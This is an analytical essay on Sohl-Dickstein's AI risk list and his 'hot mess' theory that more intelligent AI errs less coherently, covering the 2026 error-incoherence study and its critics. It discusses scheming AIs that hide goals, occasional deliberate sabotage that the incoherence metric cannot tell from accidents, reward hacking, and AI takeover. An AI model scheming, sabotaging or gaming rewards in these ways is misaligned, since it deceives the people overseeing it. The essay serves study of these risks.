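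Official statistics measure the last step, the number of people in work. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier. For the rate to reach 20%, an arbitrary threshold for "massive", about 28 million more Americans would have to be out of work and looking for a job.

Unemployment fell without a rise in employment. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the labour force shrank by a million over the year. The number of unemployed people fell by about 900,000, so the number in work barely changed. Employers also cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000.

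There is little evidence in the figures that AI pushed those million people out. A wave of layoffs should first increase the number of people unemployed for less than five weeks, but that number fell by 623,000 over the year. Only 328,000 people outside the labour force counted as discouraged, meaning they believed there were no jobs for them. However, these figures can't isolate AI's effect, and gains in some occupations could hide losses in others. Rainey credits investment in AI with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November.

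The United States has so far seen no mass unemployment. This is consistent both with Sohl-Dickstein's expectation that many jobs would change before they disappeared and with the view that those jobs will never disappear.

### Seven people and one share

The small groups whose power worried Sohl-Dickstein included the leaders of Anthropic, now his employer. The company filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026.

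Anthropic's IPO filing creates five classes of common stock, and only one is for sale, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Public shareholders get one vote per share. But a single special share carries 50.1% of the voting power, according to Wise (2026) in *Anthropic IPO Live*. That share belongs to Founder LLC, a company whose seven members include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Founder LLC can therefore outvote all the other shareholders combined.

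However, the 50.1% applies only to general shareholder matters, and a separate trust elects most of the board, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The founders therefore can't use the special share to choose most of the directors who oversee them. But the trust is also a small group, so power is still divided among only a few people.

The structure could also reduce a different risk on Sohl-Dickstein's list, that of pursuing a proxy goal too efficiently. A share price is a proxy goal, and investors who pursue it this way could push a company to release a model too early. According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, one purpose of the extra votes was to protect the leaders from outside shareholders. The founders can resist that pressure, but outside shareholders will find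 it hard to stop them if the founders' judgement is bad.

A filing like this is strong evidence about legal rights, because a company can face penalties for misleading investors. It can't show how the seven will use their votes, whether they will agree, or whether Anthropic's AI will give them power over anyone outside the company. Control of a company is only part of what Sohl-Dickstein feared, and the rest depends on how powerful its AI becomes.

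The persuasion experiments give limited evidence of how manipulation and concentrated power could combine. Chen and colleagues found that Anthropic's models were the most persuasive of those from four companies. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even when both sides of a contest use the same AI, its supplier can favor one side by deciding which positions its models will argue for. But a small open model caught up with GPT-4o in persuasiveness, which suggests that no supplier can keep persuasive AI to itself.

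### The forecast

Sohl-Dickstein's range for the arrival of broadly human-level AI runs from September 2027 to September 2063. Because the range spans 36 years, it is likely to include the actual date. As of the end of 2026, if the date falls outside the range, it is more likely to be before September 2027 than after September 2063.

Chen and colleagues collected measurements from late 2025. The best model succeeded half the time on tasks that took human professionals almost five hours, and the length of tasks that models could complete at that rate had been doubling about every seven months. The top score on a benchmark of research-level mathematics had risen from 1% to 41% in eighteen months. Models have since improved well beyond this, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

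Whether that is nearly "broadly human-level" depends on what the phrase includes, and Sohl-Dickstein didn't define it. If it means intellectual work, 2027 looks plausible and 2063 looks very late. He expected physical work to shift suddenly to cheap, adaptable robots. If the phrase includes that work too, success at software, mathematics and persuasion is much weaker evidence about the date.

His case for working on the early harms first would also be weaker if AI reached human level as early as 2027 or 2028. With unemployment starting from 4.0%, job losses may not weaken society before the greater dangers arrive.

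## How the list fits the hot mess view, and how that view has been tested

In September, Sohl-Dickstein called misaligned superintelligence improbable but said little about why. His reasons are in the March post and depend on coherence, by which he means how well a single consistent set of goals explains what an entity does. A thermostat is extremely coherent because everything it does helps maintain one temperature. Someone who buys a gym membership every January and never goes is less coherent.

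Sohl-Dickstein's hot mess theory is that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently. He started from people, who seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet but constantly sabotage their own plans. He saw similar behaviour in language models. When a model did something unexpected, the action was usually ill-conceived and almost never aimed at some other clear goal. A slightly different prompt or random seed might have changed the result. He also argues that acting only in pursuit of one goal is an extremely strong constraint on any system, and that it should be harder for more complex systems to satisfy.

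The paperclip scenario needs a machine that is much more coherent than any human or human institution, which Sohl-Dickstein calls supercoherence. If intelligence brings incoherence instead, the machine would probably undermine its own attempt to take over. It could still do damage, but he expects this to look like industrial accidents or misinformation. He also expects more warning, because an incoherent AI would be an obvious mess at every stage of development, while a coherent one with a slightly wrong goal might cooperate until the moment it turned on people. He thinks researchers should worry if intelligence and coherence ever start rising together. That would be a useful warning sign, although a coherent system able to hide its goal could presumably fake incoherence too.

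### Entries that need reliable AI

The hot mess theory creates a problem for the rest of the list. If smarter AI is too incoherent to seize power for itself, it may also be too incoherent to help a dictator keep power. A secret police force needs a model that identifies dissidents consistently, a manipulation campaign needs one that keeps pushing the same candidate, and an autonomous weapon has to attack the right side.

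Sohl-Dickstein suggests an answer in the March post, where he discusses how his own conclusion could mislead. An entity's effective capability is roughly its raw capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. To use invented numbers, an older system with a raw capability of 10 that applies half of it coherently would have an effective capability of 5. A newer system with a raw capability of 100 that applies only a fifth of it coherently would have an effective capability of 20. The newer system would be a hotter mess but four times as effective. It would be less effective than the older one only if its coherent fraction fell below one-twentieth.

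This keeps the risks from surveillance, manipulation and weapons plausible, but it does the same for misaligned superintelligence, because the product is the same whether the goal is a dictator's or the machine's own. Sohl-Dickstein says that researchers can and should measure effective capability. Until they do, falling coherence alone can't justify rating a coup by the machine so much less likely than one by a dictator.

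A better defence is that human operators can supply the coherence the AI lacks. A ministry can split surveillance into millions of short jobs, rerun the ones that look odd, and replace a model that keeps failing. The model doesn't have to keep track of the ministry's goal from one job to the next. An AI that seizes power for itself gets no such help, and has to stick to one aim for months while people try to stop it. Sohl-Dickstein comes close to this idea in the March post, where he suggests that a corporation's internal rules may get many people to pursue a more coherent goal than any of them could alone, and that AI developers might do well to build frameworks in which many models work together. But a company run entirely by AIs could have such rules too, which makes gradual loss of human control more worrying.

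The September list also has no separate entry for incoherent misbehaviour, although Sohl-Dickstein had written in March that this seemed the kind of misalignment "more likely to happen in practice". Confident falsehoods appear under present-day harms, and unexpected harms could include anything, but no entry is about an AI that runs a chemical plant well for a year and then opens the wrong valve for no reason. The omission is odd because he expects people to hand more and more decisions to AI.

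### Sixty entities, ranked by hand

Sohl-Dickstein first tested the theory by surveying people he knew. Four of them each drew up a list, covering machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people, and institutions such as companies and governments. Five people then sorted all 60 entities by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence. There were 14 participants in all, because one person did two of these jobs. To keep the raters from creating a link between intelligence and coherence themselves, Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell them his hypothesis, shuffled the starting order, and had nobody judge both qualities.

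The results fitted the theory. Within each category (living creatures, organisations and machine learning models), the more intelligent one group of raters ranked an entity, the less coherent the other group tended to rank it. However, raters judged machine learning models to be far less coherent than living creatures of the same intelligence.

The raters largely agreed about intelligence, but their rankings for coherence differed widely. This may be partly because the question asked about coherence in three ways: how well one fixed goal explains the entity's behaviour, how consistent its goals are, and how well it avoids undermining itself. A person with six hobbies does badly on the first measure but may do well on the third. Sohl-Dickstein also suggests that people may call a creature incoherent when they don't understand it. A crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so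 because it does more things that puzzle humans.

The choice of entities could also produce some of the pattern. An organisation that is neither clever nor consistent rarely becomes famous enough to be listed. Leaving out such organisations would tend to make the cleverer ones on the list look less consistent, even if the two qualities were unrelated among organisations in general. This explanation works less well for animals, because they can be famous without being consistent.

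Sohl-Dickstein calls the exercise a pilot that collects the subjective judgements of a small group with similar backgrounds. He defends using opinions on the grounds that the argument for a misaligned superintelligence relies on the same fuzzy words, so it makes sense to ask what informed people mean by them. That defence is fair, but the rankings are very weak evidence about what a future machine would do.

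### Asking the same question thirty times

Among his ideas for a better test, Sohl-Dickstein had suggested checking how much a model's performance changes with details such as the random seed. In January 2026, Hägele and colleagues published a study along these lines. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and looked at whether the mistakes were the same each time. The part of the error that repeats is bias, and the part that changes from attempt to attempt is variance:

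error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the share that comes from variance, added up over a set of questions:

error-incoherence = total variance ÷ total error

A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, as a machine with a fixed wrong goal would. A score of 1 means none of its error is consistent.

Error-incoherence measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when total error falls. Suppose an old model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10. Its total error is 0.40 and its error-incoherence is 0.25. A new model improves on both, with a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.05. Its total error drops to 0.07, but its error-incoherence rises to 0.71.

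Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, which comes in several sizes. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), real software problems (SWE-bench), and questions about safety, such as whether a model cares about its own survival. They chose the models in the summer of 2025, and developers have since released far more capable ones.

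Their most robust result is that errors were more incoherent on questions the models reasoned about for longer, and on software tasks that took more actions. Hard questions take more reasoning, so difficulty might have been the cause. To check, they split the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were substantially more incoherent.

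*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) offers a different explanation. On many questions, a short chain of plausible reasoning may justify only one or two of the answers, while a long chain can justify more. In that case the pattern comes from the questions and isn't evidence about the models. This is a good objection to the idea that models become less coherent as they reason longer. It matters less for prediction, because if long deliberation makes more wrong answers available, an AI doing long jobs will still fail in scattered ways.

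Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers to each GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias stayed the same. For the new model in the invented example, averaging ten attempts would cut variance from 0.05 to 0.005 and error-incoherence from 0.71 to 0.20. Hägele and colleagues consider averaging impractical for an AI that acts in the world, because it usually can't undo an action and try again. But it could draft a plan many times before acting, so developers may be able to remove some of the incoherence by using more compute.

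### Does size make it worse?

The 2023 theory was about intelligence rather than length, and the results on intelligence are mixed. On easy questions, error-incoherence fell as Qwen3 models got larger. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose, and the trend was noisy.

A toy experiment gave the theory more support. Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical surface. As the models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned the right target faster than they learned to reach it reliably. If that held for advanced AI in general, it would learn what its makers wanted before it could consistently pursue any other goal.

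When critics said the paper had oversold its results on size, Sohl-Dickstein replied that two of its three settings show a robust link between intelligence and incoherence. Those two are this toy experiment and the 2023 ranking exercise, which the paper reports again. The third, which gave mixed results, is the only one that measures real language models. His conclusion is also weaker than the original theory. He now says that greater intelligence "does not consistently reduce" the incoherence of errors, and relies on the link between length and incoherence to argue that smarter models will fail more incoherently because they will be given longer tasks.

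### Amoebas and bleach

Even a perfect measure of coherence might not show how much power something has over others. In a comment on the March post, the pseudonymous writer gwern argues that people are far less coherent than amoebas, yet kill them all the time by pouring bleach down the drain. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, considers this comment a sufficient refutation of the post. The raters put the US Congress near the bottom for coherence, and it still passes laws that everyone in the country has to obey.

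gwern takes Sohl-Dickstein to assume that a powerful agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also more coherent. That isn't quite fair, since the March post allows for accidents and for incoherent systems that are nevertheless more effective. But the objection does weaken the comfort he takes from the theory. Nobody who cleans a drain has a plan against amoebas. With a big enough gap in power, an accident can be as final as a conquest, and the phrase "industrial accident" quietly assumes that the accident stays the size of a factory.

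gwern also asks how fast incoherence would have to grow to cancel out the growth in power. The 2026 study doesn't answer this, because error-incoherence isn't a measure of power. And companies are working hard on AI that can stick to long tasks, since an AI that can't is much less use to a customer. Sohl-Dickstein replies that they are pushing down the total error, not choosing how it divides between bias and variance. He even expects smarter models to act more like optimisers of whatever training rewarded. What he wants to know is how they will fail when they do fail. This is a reasonable question, but it is a long way from the claim that smarter machines are hotter messes.

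### The argument over a word

RobertM's two main complaints about the 2026 paper are that it defines "incoherence" technically but draws conclusions that depend on the ordinary meaning, and that it claims more about superintelligence than the experiments can support. He imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all its error is variance, so it is extremely "incoherent" by the paper's definition, but he doesn't see why this should reassure anyone that it won't coherently pursue goals against his interests. Sohl-Dickstein thinks it should reassure people somewhat, because any bad goal the model pursued would differ between copies and over time.

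RobertM also says that the paper basically assumes away deceptive schemers, meaning AIs that hide a goal and wait. Sohl-Dickstein answers that a schemer fits easily into the framework as a case of bias, because it consistently achieves an outcome its makers don't want. That is true once the schemer acts, but while it waits it behaves well, so the only errors to measure are genuine mistakes.

A schemer that acts only some of the time is harder still to detect this way. Hägele and colleagues scored software tasks by which automatic tests the model's code passed. If a model fails one of those tests on 10% of its attempts, the squared bias is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so error-incoherence is 0.9. A model that deliberately failed that test one time in ten, always for the same purpose, would get the same score, so a high score doesn't show whether the failures are accidents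 or occasional sabotage.

The same arithmetic also strengthens Hägele and colleagues' finding that errors are less coherent on longer tasks. A model that fails the test on 80% of its attempts has an error-incoherence of only 0.2, so more frequent failure on a single test lowers the score. If longer tasks are harder, this effect alone should make their errors look more coherent.

The authors accepted part of the criticism. One of them commented under RobertM's post that "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The paper now uses "error-incoherence" where its conference abstract used "incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the accompanying blog post, which he said the team had put together much more hastily than the paper, and wrote, "This was my fault". The corrected post replaces a heading that said scale "doesn't imply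 supercoherence" with the narrower claim that scale doesn't imply more coherent errors. He still defends the paper. He expects measured trends to predict the errors of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do, because trends in small models have often held for much larger ones.

RobertM also made corrections after David Johnston commented on how the critique had reported the results. Johnston offers a better argument for the paper's conclusion than the paper does. If an AI became very good at achieving things in general before it learned the right things to achieve, its failures should be consistent, because it would competently pursue the wrong goals. One example is a video game agent that was supposed to collect a coin but learned to run to the right instead. Scattered failures are therefore some evidence against this kind of AI. He thinks a fair summary would call the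 evidence "extremely weak", which seems about right for experiments made mostly of exam questions and software bugs. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026) adds that the scattered failures are of at least three kinds, with different causes and fixes.

### Goals that people train in

Hägele and colleagues point out the most important limit on their result. They divide bias into two parts: the gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what the training rewarded and what the developers wanted. The second gap hardly exists on a science exam, because training rewards the right answer and the developers want the right answer too. They worry that this gap would come to dominate where developers specify the goal badly, because greater capability shrinks all the other error.

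Suppose that a badly chosen reward adds a squared bias of 0.05, that greater capability doesn't reduce it, and that there is no other bias. A weak model with a variance of 0.10 has an error-incoherence of 0.67, while a very capable one with a variance of 0.001 has an error-incoherence of 0.02. The capable model pursues the wrong goal almost perfectly coherently. This creates the risk of the strong version of Goodhart's law, which is why Hägele and colleagues want relatively more research on badly specified goals and on reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted.

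The exception covers the scenario that the theory was meant to make unlikely. The paperclip machine pursues the goal its owner gave it, rather than drifting into an odd one of its own. In March, Sohl-Dickstein described the popular fear as one about an AI whose objectives people had misspecified. The 2026 results give him some reason to doubt that an AI would consistently pursue a goal nobody trained it to have, but much less reason to doubt that it would pursue a bad goal it was trained to have.
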